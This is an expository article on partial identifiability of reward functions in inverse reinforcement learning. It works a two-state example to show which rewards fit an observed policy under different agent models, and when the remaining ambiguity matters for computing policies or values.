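# Partial identifiability of reward functions and when the remaining ambiguity is harmless

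## What can be learned about a reward by watching an agent

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and researchers usually assume that the agent acts to collect a large total over time. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

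Behaviour alone seldom determines the reward function. Two different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can tell them apart, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They call such a reward partially identifiable, a term from econometrics, because unlimited data would narrow the candidates to a set but not to a single reward. If someone wants a reward in order to compute a good plan, the ambiguity is harmless when every reward in the set yields the same plan as the true one. For another purpose, rewards in the same set may lead to opposite decisions.

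### Origins of the problem

The question comes from control engineering. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, derived the criteria that would make a given policy optimal under the system's constraints, in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the general problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic loss. His solution included a test that some control laws fail, so a given behaviour may fit many criteria of a certain kind or none. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, derived the conditions under which two criteria yield the same control law when the system's dynamics are fixed.

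In economics, revealed preference theory treats a consumer's purchases or an investor's trades as evidence about their preferences. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as similar in spirit to the inverse problem. Skalse and colleagues point to a closer parallel in the econometrics of dynamic discrete choice, which models people who choose repeatedly among a few options and has its own long literature on identifiability.

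*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem into machine learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell with observing that it is ill-posed, meaning that it has no unique solution. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and called the set's large size "degeneracy". Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. To get a single answer, they proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This rule is convenient because it always returns a reward, but nothing in the data shows that the reward is the agent's own. Rolland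 and colleagues say the same of many later selection rules.

### Environment, reward and policy

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics and a discount factor. At each step, the agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities are the dynamics. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $0 \le \gamma < 1$. An environment together with a reward is called a Markov decision process. Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues note that this adds no generality in a single fixed environment, because averaging over the next states gives a function of $s$ and $a$.

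A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from each state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

An optimal policy is one whose value is the highest attainable in every state.

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has two deterministic actions, "stay" and "switch", and a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else, so the optimal policy is to go to B and stay there. Starting in B, this policy collects $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, so the optimal value of B is 2. Switching from A earns nothing and puts the agent in B one step later, so the optimal value of A is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

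### Agents that sometimes take the worse action

A strictly optimal agent in this environment switches in A and stays in B. Someone watching it learns which action is best in each state but not by how much, and can infer very little about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits, since every policy is then optimal. So does a reward that gives 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other. Cao and colleagues allow the reward for the observed action to be any positive number in each state, but some of these rewards don't fit. If switching in A gave 10 and staying in B gave 1, the agent would do better to alternate between the two states.

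For this reason much of the theory assumes a less rigid agent, one that follows a soft-optimal policy. Such an agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's choice,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s),$$

which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and which for two actions peaks at about 0.69 when the odds are even. The number $\lambda$ is the temperature. As it falls towards zero the agent becomes strictly optimal, and as it rises the agent spreads its choices more and more evenly.

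Three equations pin the soft-optimal policy down. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the worth of taking action $a$ now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and $V(s)$ is now the soft value, which includes the randomness bonus:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),\qquad \pi(a|s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. In the two-state environment at temperature 1 the equations reduce to

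$$V(A)=\log\left(e^{V(A)/2}+e^{V(B)/2}\right),\qquad V(B)=\log\left(e^{1+V(B)/2}+e^{V(A)/2}\right).$$

The solution is $V(A)\approx 1.76$ and $V(B)\approx 2.46$, somewhat above the optimal values of 1 and 2 because of the bonus. The agent switches in A with probability 0.586 and stays in B with probability 0.794.

These probabilities carry more information than a bare list of best actions. Dividing one by another and taking logarithms gives

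$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'),$$

so an observer who knows the temperature can read off how much better one action is than another. In A switching beats staying by about 0.35, and in B staying beats switching by about 1.35.

Soft optimality is an assumption about how people or machines choose, and other assumptions give different probabilities. Skalse and colleagues also study the Boltzmann-rational agent, which computes the strictly optimal values and only then adds noise to its choices. With the same reward and noise strength, it would switch in A with probability 0.62 and stay in B with probability 0.82.

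### Taking sampling error out of the question

A real observer has a finite record, so their estimates contain sampling error. After 10,000 visits to A, the share of visits on which the agent switched would typically lie within half a percentage point of 58.6 per cent, and more visits would shrink the error further. Cao and colleagues remove this error by assuming that the observer watches forever. A soft-optimal agent tries every action in every state it visits, so if every state can be reached from every other, each combination of state and action occurs infinitely often. The observer can then learn both the policy and the dynamics exactly by counting.

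In the pure form of the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, actions, dynamics, discount factor, temperature and policy, and has to find the reward. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward is not due to limited data, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

An observer can learn the dynamics and the policy by counting transitions and actions, but must assume the discount factor and the temperature $\lambda$. The assumed temperature sets the scale of the inferred reward, because doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer who does not know $\lambda$ therefore cannot tell an agent with strong preferences and a high temperature from one with weak preferences and a low temperature.

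### Why the policy is not enough

If an observer already knows an agent's policy exactly, knowing the reward is useful only when the environment changes. As long as the agent keeps acting in the same environment, the policy is enough to predict or copy it.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, makes the case with American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to gain ten yards, and it often punts on the fourth, kicking the ball to the other team. Sargent imagines a season's record in which Houston, deep in its own territory, punts on fourth down 100, 93 and 100 per cent of the time in three successive weeks. Anyone could use this record to predict Houston's fourth-down play in the next game without understanding football. If the league then allowed six downs, a prediction based on the record would still be a punt on fourth down,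 which nobody who knows the game would expect.

Sargent was criticising the large statistical models that governments used to forecast the effects of economic policy. These models described how people had behaved under past policies and assumed they would behave the same way under new ones. The objection, known as the Lucas critique after the economist Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976, is that people's decision rules are their best responses to their environment, so the rules change when the environment does. Sargent blamed this mistake for the failure of models from the late 1960s to predict output, employment and prices in the 1970s, when deficits and money growth were unprecedented. He was a leading advocate of the rival approach, and the football example is the better argument because it doesn't depend on any view of what went wrong in the 1970s. Rolland and colleagues give a similar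 example from finance. Assessing a Tobin tax, a small levy on financial transactions, requires knowing what investors gain from trading, which a record of how they traded without the tax does not show.

Suppose, for example, that state A of the two-state environment changes so that "stay" moves the agent to B and "switch" leaves it in A, while B works as before. An imitator that had copied the original optimal policy would choose "switch" in A forever and earn nothing. A planner that knew the reward would compute the new optimal policy, choose "stay" in A, and again get a value of 1 from that state.

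Cao and colleagues conclude from the Lucas critique that predicting what an agent will do under changed conditions may require the specific reward the agent faces, not just any reward that explains its observed policy. A reward that merely fits the observed policy is enough to imitate the agent in its current environment, but it can give wrong predictions in a new one.

### A second reward that fits

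The specific reward is needed, but the observed policy is consistent with more than one. In state A, for example, switching beats staying by 0.35 even though both actions earn exactly 0 immediately, so the whole advantage comes from where the agent will be next. An observer who sees only the 0.35 cannot tell whether an action gives a high reward now or leads to a good state. Cao and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the fact that $Q$ adds the immediate reward to the value of future rewards, and behaviour depends only on the sum.

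A look-alike reward for the same environment gives 3 for staying in A, 6 for switching out of A, 1 for staying in B and −3 for switching out of B.

| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Look-alike reward | Optimal policy | Soft-optimal policy, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.414 |
| A | switch | B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.586 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.794 |
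| B | switch | A | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.206 |

The last two columns hold for both rewards. An agent that cared about the look-alike reward would have exactly the same action probabilities as one that cared about the true reward, and the general formula for fitting rewards shows why. But the two rewards describe very different goals. Nothing that happens in A gives any immediate reward under the true reward. Under the look-alike reward, leaving A gives more than any other single action, and staying in A gives three times as much per step as staying in B.

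An analyst who watched this agent forever would still see nothing in its behavior that favored one of these rewards over the other. Which other rewards would fit that behavior equally well, and for what purposes does the choice among them matter?

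## Listing every reward that fits the observed behaviour

Which rewards fit an observed policy depends on how the observer assumes the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) call this assumption a behavioural model and define it as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, with the environment's dynamics built in. The rewards that fit are all those for which the function returns the observed policy.

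The choice of behavioural model can change every entry in the list. If an observer watches the soft-optimal agent of the two-state environment and correctly assumes soft optimality at temperature 1, the true reward is among those that fit. Suppose a second observer sees the same choices but assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with the same noise strength. This observer must interpret the advantages of the better actions, 0.35 in A and 1.35 in B, as differences between strictly optimal values. Under the true reward those differences would be 0.5 and 1.5, so the true reward doesn't fit. One reward that does fit assigns 1 to staying in B, 0 to switching in A and about 0.15 to each of the other two actions.

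A third observer assumes the agent is strictly optimal. Such an agent randomises only between equally good actions, so this observer concludes that it is indifferent in both states, and a reward of zero everywhere fits. No reward appears in more than one of the three lists. If the assumed model is wrong, the true reward may be missing from the list, and observing the agent for longer will not add it.

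### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward do not affect the policy under any of these three models. The best known comes from a practical problem with reward shaping, the common practice of adding bonuses to a reward to guide a learner towards its goal. Suppose a designer wants the two-state agent to reach B sooner, and adds a bonus of 4 each time it switches from A to B. A strictly optimal agent will now alternate between the states, because from B this is worth about 2.67, while staying there forever is still worth only 2.

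Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that do not come from a potential. A potential $\Phi$ assigns one number to each state, and the numbers can be anything. Potential shaping adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. With $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=8$, the move from A to B still earns the designer's bonus of 4. But staying in B now costs 4 per step and switching back to A costs 8, and the optimal agent once more goes to B and stays.

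To see why shaping never changes the optimal policy, add up the shaped rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, writing $r_t$ for the original reward at step $t$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts the same amount, leaving only the first and last potentials. The last one is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, and this term shrinks to zero as the path grows longer because $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded on a finite set of states. The total over an infinite path therefore falls by $\Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the value of every policy from $s_0$ shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The argument doesn't depend on the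 dynamics, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

In environments that can end, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the agent earns nothing more. Otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ would depend on when and where the agent finished, and the agent could gain by finishing early or late. This requirement is also why adding a constant to the reward is safe only in environments that never end. There, a constant potential $k$ adds $(\gamma-1)k$ to the reward at every step, so shaping can produce any constant. If the agent can end the task, an extra reward of 1 per step gives it a reason to prolong the task.

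*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes that are safe in every environment. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change may make a worse policy look optimal. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the dynamics, so other changes may also be safe, depending on the model of the agent.

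### The complete list for a soft-optimal agent

For a soft-optimal agent whose reward depends on the state and the action, Cao and colleagues give the whole list in one formula. Take an observed policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value function:

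$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Half of the proof is a rearrangement. Suppose some reward $r$ fits, and let $v$ be its soft value function. The soft-optimal policy satisfies $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-v(s)$. Replacing $Q(s,a)$ by the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and solving for $r$, gives the formula, so no other reward with the value function $v$ can fit.

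The other half has to show that every choice of $v$ works. Define $r$ by the formula. The immediate reward plus the discounted expected $v$ of the next state is then $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$, and

$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)}{\lambda}\right)=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=v(s),$$

because probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the equation for the soft value function under this reward. It remains to rule out a second solution. If $V$ also solves the equation, the difference $g=V-v$ satisfies

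$$\exp\left(\frac{g(s)}{\lambda}\right)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp\left(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\right).$$

Look at the state where $g$ takes its largest value, $M$. The left side is $e^{M/\lambda}$. The right side is an average of terms that are each at most $e^{\gamma M/\lambda}$. Hence $M\le\gamma M$, and since $\gamma<1$, $M$ cannot be positive. The same reasoning at the smallest value shows that it cannot be negative. So $g$ is zero everywhere, $v$ is the agent's actual soft value function, and the soft-optimal policy is $\pi$. (Cao and colleagues reach the same two bounds with Jensen's inequality.)

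The observer can therefore choose any value function, and that choice determines the reward. The policy contains no direct information about the agent's actual value function, but an observer who learned it from another source could compute the reward.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers in each state, since its probabilities there must add up to 1. That leaves $nk-n(k-1)=n$ free numbers, one per state. For example, an environment with ten states and four actions has 40 unknown rewards, and a perfectly known policy gives 30 independent constraints on them, leaving 10 free numbers. One of the free numbers is trivial, because raising $v$ by the same amount $c$ in every state just adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward. The other $n-1$ change how the rewards compare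 with one another.

If the value functions of any two rewards in the list differ by $w$, the rewards differ by $w(s)$ minus the discounted expected value of $w$ at the next state. This difference is potential shaping with the potential $-w$, averaged over next states. So for a soft-optimal agent in a single environment, potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in $r(s,a)$.

The theorem also implies that every policy giving each action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. In Kalman's linear control systems, a policy can fail a test of optimality, but soft optimality has no such test in a single environment. An observer who assumes it will therefore always find a reward that fits, even if the agent chooses in some quite different way.

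Some methods pick one reward from the list implicitly. Setting $v$ to zero in every state leaves $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. In the two-state environment this reward is −0.88 for staying in A, −0.53 for switching in A, −0.23 for staying in B and −1.58 for switching in B. An agent with this reward expects the same future from either state, so it compares only immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that the popular maximum-entropy methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a constant value function, and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, over a fixed number of steps, fitting rewards of this form with a standard inverse method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is plain imitation. The paper also extends the identifiability results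 from finite environments to general state and action spaces.

### Where the look-alike reward comes from

The formula produces the look-alike reward of the two-state environment in one step. The soft values under the true reward are about 1.76 in A and 2.46 in B. Add 6 to the value of A, leave B alone, and apply the formula with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$:

| State | Action | $\log\pi$ | Plus $v$ of this state | Minus half of $v$ of the next state | Reward |
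|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −0.88 | 7.76 | 3.88 | 3 |
| A | switch | −0.53 | 7.76 | 1.23 | 6 |
| B | stay | −0.23 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1 |
| B | switch | −1.58 | 2.46 | 3.88 | −3 |

The change adds 6 to the reward for every action taken in A and subtracts 3 from the reward for every move that leads to A. Staying in A does both, so its reward rises by 3. When the agent moves to A, it loses the 3 one step before it gains the 6. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 6 one step away is worth 3 now, so the two cancel and the agent has no more or less reason to go to A than before. Once in A, it gets the extra 6 whichever action it takes.

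Every reward on the list comes from adding some number $p$ to the value of A and some number $q$ to the value of B. The rewards are then $p/2$ for staying in A, $p-q/2$ for switching in A, $1+q/2$ for staying in B and $q-p/2$ for switching in B. The look-alike has $p=6$ and $q=0$. Setting $p=q$ adds $p/2$ to all four rewards, so an observer who could learn $p-q$ would identify the reward up to a constant.

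Every fitting reward gives the same difference in discounted total between two action sequences of equal length that start in the same state and end in the same state. Potential shaping changes both totals by the same amount, because all the potentials cancel except the first and last. For example, an agent starting in A can stay once and then switch, or switch at once and then stay in B, and either way it is in B after two steps. The first plan earns 0 and the second 0.5 under the true reward, compared with 6 and 6.5 under the look-alike. The second plan is better by 0.5 under both, as it is under every reward in the list.

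### Agents that only take the best action

A strictly optimal agent reveals at most which actions are best in each state. Skalse and colleagues call the changes that keep the set of best actions intact optimality-preserving transformations, and potential shaping is a special case. A reward fits if some function $\Psi$, with one number per state, satisfies

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\Psi(s')\le\Psi(s)$$

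for every state and action, with equality for the best actions and for no others.

This condition also gives a way to construct every reward with the right best actions. For any choice of $\Psi$, each best action gets the reward $\Psi(s)$ minus the discounted expected $\Psi$ of the next state, and every other action gets anything less than the same expression evaluated for that action. Each state has at least one best action, so $\Psi(s)$ equals the largest value of the left side over actions. This equation defines the optimal value function and has only one solution, so $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward, and the actions that attain equality are the optimal ones. Conversely, any reward with the right best actions satisfies the condition when $\Psi$ is its own optimal value function, so the construction produces all of them.

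In the two-state environment, the observed policy is to switch in A and stay in B. The list consists of every reward for which a single departure from this policy loses:

$$r(A,\text{stay})<\tfrac12\big[r(A,\text{switch})+r(B,\text{stay})\big],$$

$$r(B,\text{switch})<\tfrac12\big[3\,r(B,\text{stay})-r(A,\text{switch})\big].$$

Both the true reward and the look-alike satisfy the inequalities. The reward that gives 10 for switching in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for the rest fails the second inequality, because 0 is not less than −3.5. If the two unchosen actions earn 0 and the two chosen actions earn positive rewards, the policy is optimal only as long as switching in A earns less than three times as much as staying in B.

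Varying two numbers generates every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent's behaviour. For an optimal agent, all four rewards can vary freely within the two inequalities. Multiplying the true reward by a million, or changing the reward for staying in A from 0 to −100, produces a reward that fits an optimal agent but not a soft-optimal one at the same temperature. An optimal agent behaves the same whether its preference for leaving A is mild or strong, whereas a soft-optimal agent stays less often when the preference is stronger.

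### One optimal policy or all of them

To derive the strict inequalities, Skalse and colleagues also assume that the observer sees a maximally supportive optimal policy, meaning one that takes every optimal action with positive probability. The observer can then infer that any action the agent never takes is suboptimal. Seeing the set of all optimal policies provides the same information.

An observer who sees a single optimal policy often cannot make this inference, because the agent may have chosen one of several equally good actions. The actions it avoids may be just as good as the one it takes, so "less than" in the two inequalities becomes "less than or equal to". A constant reward now fits, because it makes the two sides of each inequality equal.

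If the observer knows that the agent uses all its optimal actions, both inequalities become strict, so a constant reward satisfies neither. More generally, a constant reward then fits only if the agent takes every action in every state. This knowledge therefore rules out constant rewards, the least informative explanation, in nearly every case, but many other rewards still fit. For example, a reward of 0.001 for staying in B and 0 for everything else is almost constant, yet it satisfies both strict inequalities.

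An observer may not be able to tell whether a policy is maximally supportive, because an agent that breaks every tie in the same way behaves exactly like one that never faces a tie. Skalse and colleagues admit that the assumption may be demanding, but point out that wrongly making it does little harm if the observer only wants a good policy. The inferred reward will treat some optimal actions as inferior, but it will not make any bad action optimal.

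Without the assumption, the rewards that fit the behaviour no longer fall into separate groups. A zero reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward, including pairs of rewards that share none with each other. This is why Skalse and colleagues could not describe the case by a set of transformations. They also assume that the agent's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. In principle, an agent indifferent between two actions could choose the first with a probability whose infinite decimal expansion encoded its entire reward function. An observer could then learn more than which actions are optimal, but such an agent is very unlikely in practice.

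### Rewards that depend on the next state

Sometimes a reward should depend on what an action leads to. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket cares whether it wins, and a reward $r(s,a)$ can only record the average worth of buying one. Rewards of the form $R(s,a,s')$ can tell the outcomes apart, but this brings in another kind of ambiguity. The agent has to act before it knows the outcome, so all that affects its choice is

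$$\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

Next-state redistribution is any change to $R$ that keeps the average reward over next states the same for every state and action. Suppose switching out of A succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise left the agent in A. A reward of 0 for both outcomes would produce the same behaviour as 1 for success and −4 for failure, since $0.8\times1-0.2\times4=0$. An agent with the second reward would strongly prefer success, but it couldn't control the outcome when choosing its action.

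Redistribution also leaves the reward for impossible moves unconstrained, because these moves have probability zero in the average. In the two-state environment, which is deterministic, these are the only rewards it can change. The reward for choosing "stay" in A and landing in B could be a million or minus a million, and the agent would behave the same. This reward matters only if the dynamics change to make the move possible.

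Skalse and colleagues prove that, for soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, any reward that fits the observed behaviour can be turned into any other by potential shaping, next-state redistribution, or both. Redistribution allows far more freedom than shaping. With ten states and four actions, $R(s,a,s')$ consists of 400 numbers, and the policy still supplies only 30. Of the remaining 370 degrees of freedom, 10 come from potential shaping and 360 from redistribution. Optimality-preserving transformations already allow redistribution, because their defining condition depends on $R$ only through its average over next states.

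An analyst can rule out redistribution by considering only rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, which don't depend on the next state. Potential shaping is still possible under this restriction. The term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ depends on the next state, but replacing $\Phi(s')$ with its expected value gives a change of the permitted form, which is the change in the formula of Cao and colleagues. The restriction shortens the list by assuming that the agent's reward doesn't depend on the next state, and Skalse and colleagues caution that this assumption may or may not be warranted. If it is wrong, the shorter list omits the agent's actual reward and contains only rewards averaged over next states.

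If the reward is random, an agent that maximises its expected total reward responds only to the mean reward of each step, so the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward distribution.

### States the agent never visits

All these lists assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. In practice, the observer watches the agent and learns the policy only in the states the agent visits. A soft-optimal agent eventually visits every state it can reach from its starting point. The rewards in unreachable states can then take any value, and Skalse and colleagues show that this freedom is the only addition to the list.

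An optimal agent may leave much more unexplored. In the two-state environment, an optimal agent that starts in B stays there forever and never shows what it would do in A. Suppose that staying in A gives a reward of 1,000 per step. Being in A would then be worth 2,000 in total, or 1,000 when discounted back one step to B. Staying in B gives 1 per step, for a total of 2, so the agent would still stay there if the reward for switching to A were below −998. The observer therefore cannot tell whether A is worthless to the agent or highly rewarding but with a large penalty for entering.

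So the rewards in A can take any value if the reward for leaving B compensates for them. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern in general. The observer learns the optimal actions in the states that an optimal agent visits. In the other states, the reward can be almost anything, as long as the moves that lead there are unattractive enough that the agent avoids them.

### Agents that do not discount exponentially

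Discounting by $\gamma^t$ is called exponential discounting. According to Skalse and Abate, extensive behavioural research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which weights rewards by $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. Only under exponential discounting do an agent's preferences between future rewards never change merely because time has passed. An agent that discounts in any other way may make a plan and later prefer to abandon it.

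Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. Going home gives 0. With $k=1$, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ in advance, so the agent prefers it to going home. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so it would rather go home. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership.

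For each type, Skalse and Abate define a noisy version that is more likely to take better actions, as the Boltzmann-rational agent is. They study environments that always end within a fixed number of steps, because total reward under hyperbolic discounting can otherwise be infinite. For noisy naive and sophisticated agents, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when their $Q$ values, computed as that type of agent computes them, differ in each state by the same number $\Phi(s)$ for every action. Every choice of $\Phi$ corresponds to some reward, so there is again one free number per state.

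The rewards are harder to write down. With exponential discounting, the charge and payment in the loan that produced the look-alike reward cancel at any distance. Two steps before the agent acts in A, for example, the charge of 3 and the payment of 6 are each worth 1.5. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, they cancel one step before, because half of 6 is 3. But two steps before, the charge is worth 1.5 and the payment 2, so a naive or sophisticated agent would see a gain of 0.5. The rewards there therefore need a further correction, which affects the states before them.

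For this reason there is no simple closed formula. One has to start with the states from which the environment ends at the next step and work backwards:

$$r_2(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)-\Phi(s)-\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,W_2(s').$$

Here $Q_1$ is the Q-function for the original reward, and $W_2(s')$ is the value, discounted from $s$, of everything that follows $s'$ under the new rewards already computed. Skalse and Abate leave open which rewards fit a resolute agent's behaviour. Such an agent's policy can depend on when it reaches a state, which complicates the analysis.

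The extra freedom can mislead anyone who uses the inferred reward with exponential discounting. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would take the same loan, giving up 3 to receive something it values at 5.4. Enlarging such loans can produce a reward that still fits the hyperbolic agent but changes the planner's optimal policy. Skalse and Abate prove that this is possible for every true reward in nearly every environment they consider, unless the planner and the agent give the same weight to a reward one step away.

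### Agent models and their fitting rewards

The lists below cover rewards $r(s,a)$. For rewards $R(s,a,s')$, they apply to the average over next states, and next-state redistribution gives further rewards that fit the same behaviour.

| Assumed agent | What the observer learns | Fitting rewards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | How much better each action is than the others, in soft $Q$ values | $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$, for any $v$ | Cao and colleagues |
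| Boltzmann-rational | How much better each action is than the others, in strictly optimal $Q$ values | Any one fitting reward and all its potential shapings, averaged over next states | Skalse and colleagues |
| Optimal, takes every optimal action | The set of optimal actions in each state | $\Psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Psi(s')$ for optimal actions and anything lower for the others, for any $\Psi$ | Skalse and colleagues |
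| Optimal, may skip some optimal actions | Some optimal actions in each state | As in the row above, but the other actions may tie, so zero everywhere fits | Skalse and colleagues |
| Optimal, takes every optimal action, seen only in the states it visits | The set of optimal actions in those states | Elsewhere almost anything, provided that going there does not pay | Skalse and colleagues |
| Noisy naive or sophisticated, any discounting, environment that always ends | How much better each action is than the others, in that agent's own $Q$ values | One reward for each potential $\Phi$, found by working backwards | Skalse and Abate |
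| Noisy resolute, non-exponential discounting | A policy that may depend on time | No complete list | Skalse and Abate |

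## Checking whether the ambiguity matters in the same environment

A long list of fitting rewards does no harm if every reward on it gives the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Let $f$ be the function that takes a reward and returns the data an observer would have after watching forever. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for this use if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

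$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The possible rewards can be grouped by the data they produce or by the answer they give. The ambiguity is harmless when every data group lies wholly inside one answer group or, in mathematical terms, when the partition by data refines the partition by answers. The observer can tell which data group contains the true reward, and any reward in that group then gives the same answer as the true one.

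For the soft-optimal agent of the two-state environment, the true reward and the look-alike belong to the same data group. Both give the same optimal policy, "switch in A, stay in B", but they disagree about which state is better to start in for an agent that acts optimally from then on. Starting in A is worth 1 under the true reward and 7 under the look-alike, while starting in B is worth 2 under both. One such pair is enough to show that the ambiguity is harmful for choosing a starting state.

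The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that fit the data give the same answer. For a soft-optimal agent, two such rewards can differ only by potential shaping, next-state redistribution or both, so it is enough to check that neither change affects the answer. The observer doesn't need to know the true reward for this check. If the answer can be computed from the data and the known environment, the ambiguity is harmless and no further check is needed. A policy computed from the $Q$ values leaves open everything about the reward that they leave open, so it can't settle a question that the $Q$ values don't.

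### What each use tolerates

The table shows which changes to the reward leave the answer intact in a fixed environment.

| Use | Potential shaping | Next-state redistribution | Positive scaling | Other optimality-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an optimal policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing a soft-optimal policy at a given temperature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking all policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
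| Reading off the value of a state | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing two agents' rewards number by number | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing two agents' rewards after standardising them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" means that some changes of this type alter the answer, although particular ones may not.

### Computing a policy

An optimal policy depends only on which actions are best in each state, so every optimality-preserving change to the reward function is harmless for this use. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no other change is harmless.

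Data from an optimal agent that takes all its optimal actions therefore suffice, but this result adds little, since an observer who knows an optimal policy could copy it. The result is more useful when the agent makes mistakes. If the soft-optimal agent starts in A half the time and in B half the time, it collects 0.96 on average under the true reward, while the best policy collects 1.5. A planner that optimises any reward on the agent's list will find the best policy and therefore outperform the agent it learned from.

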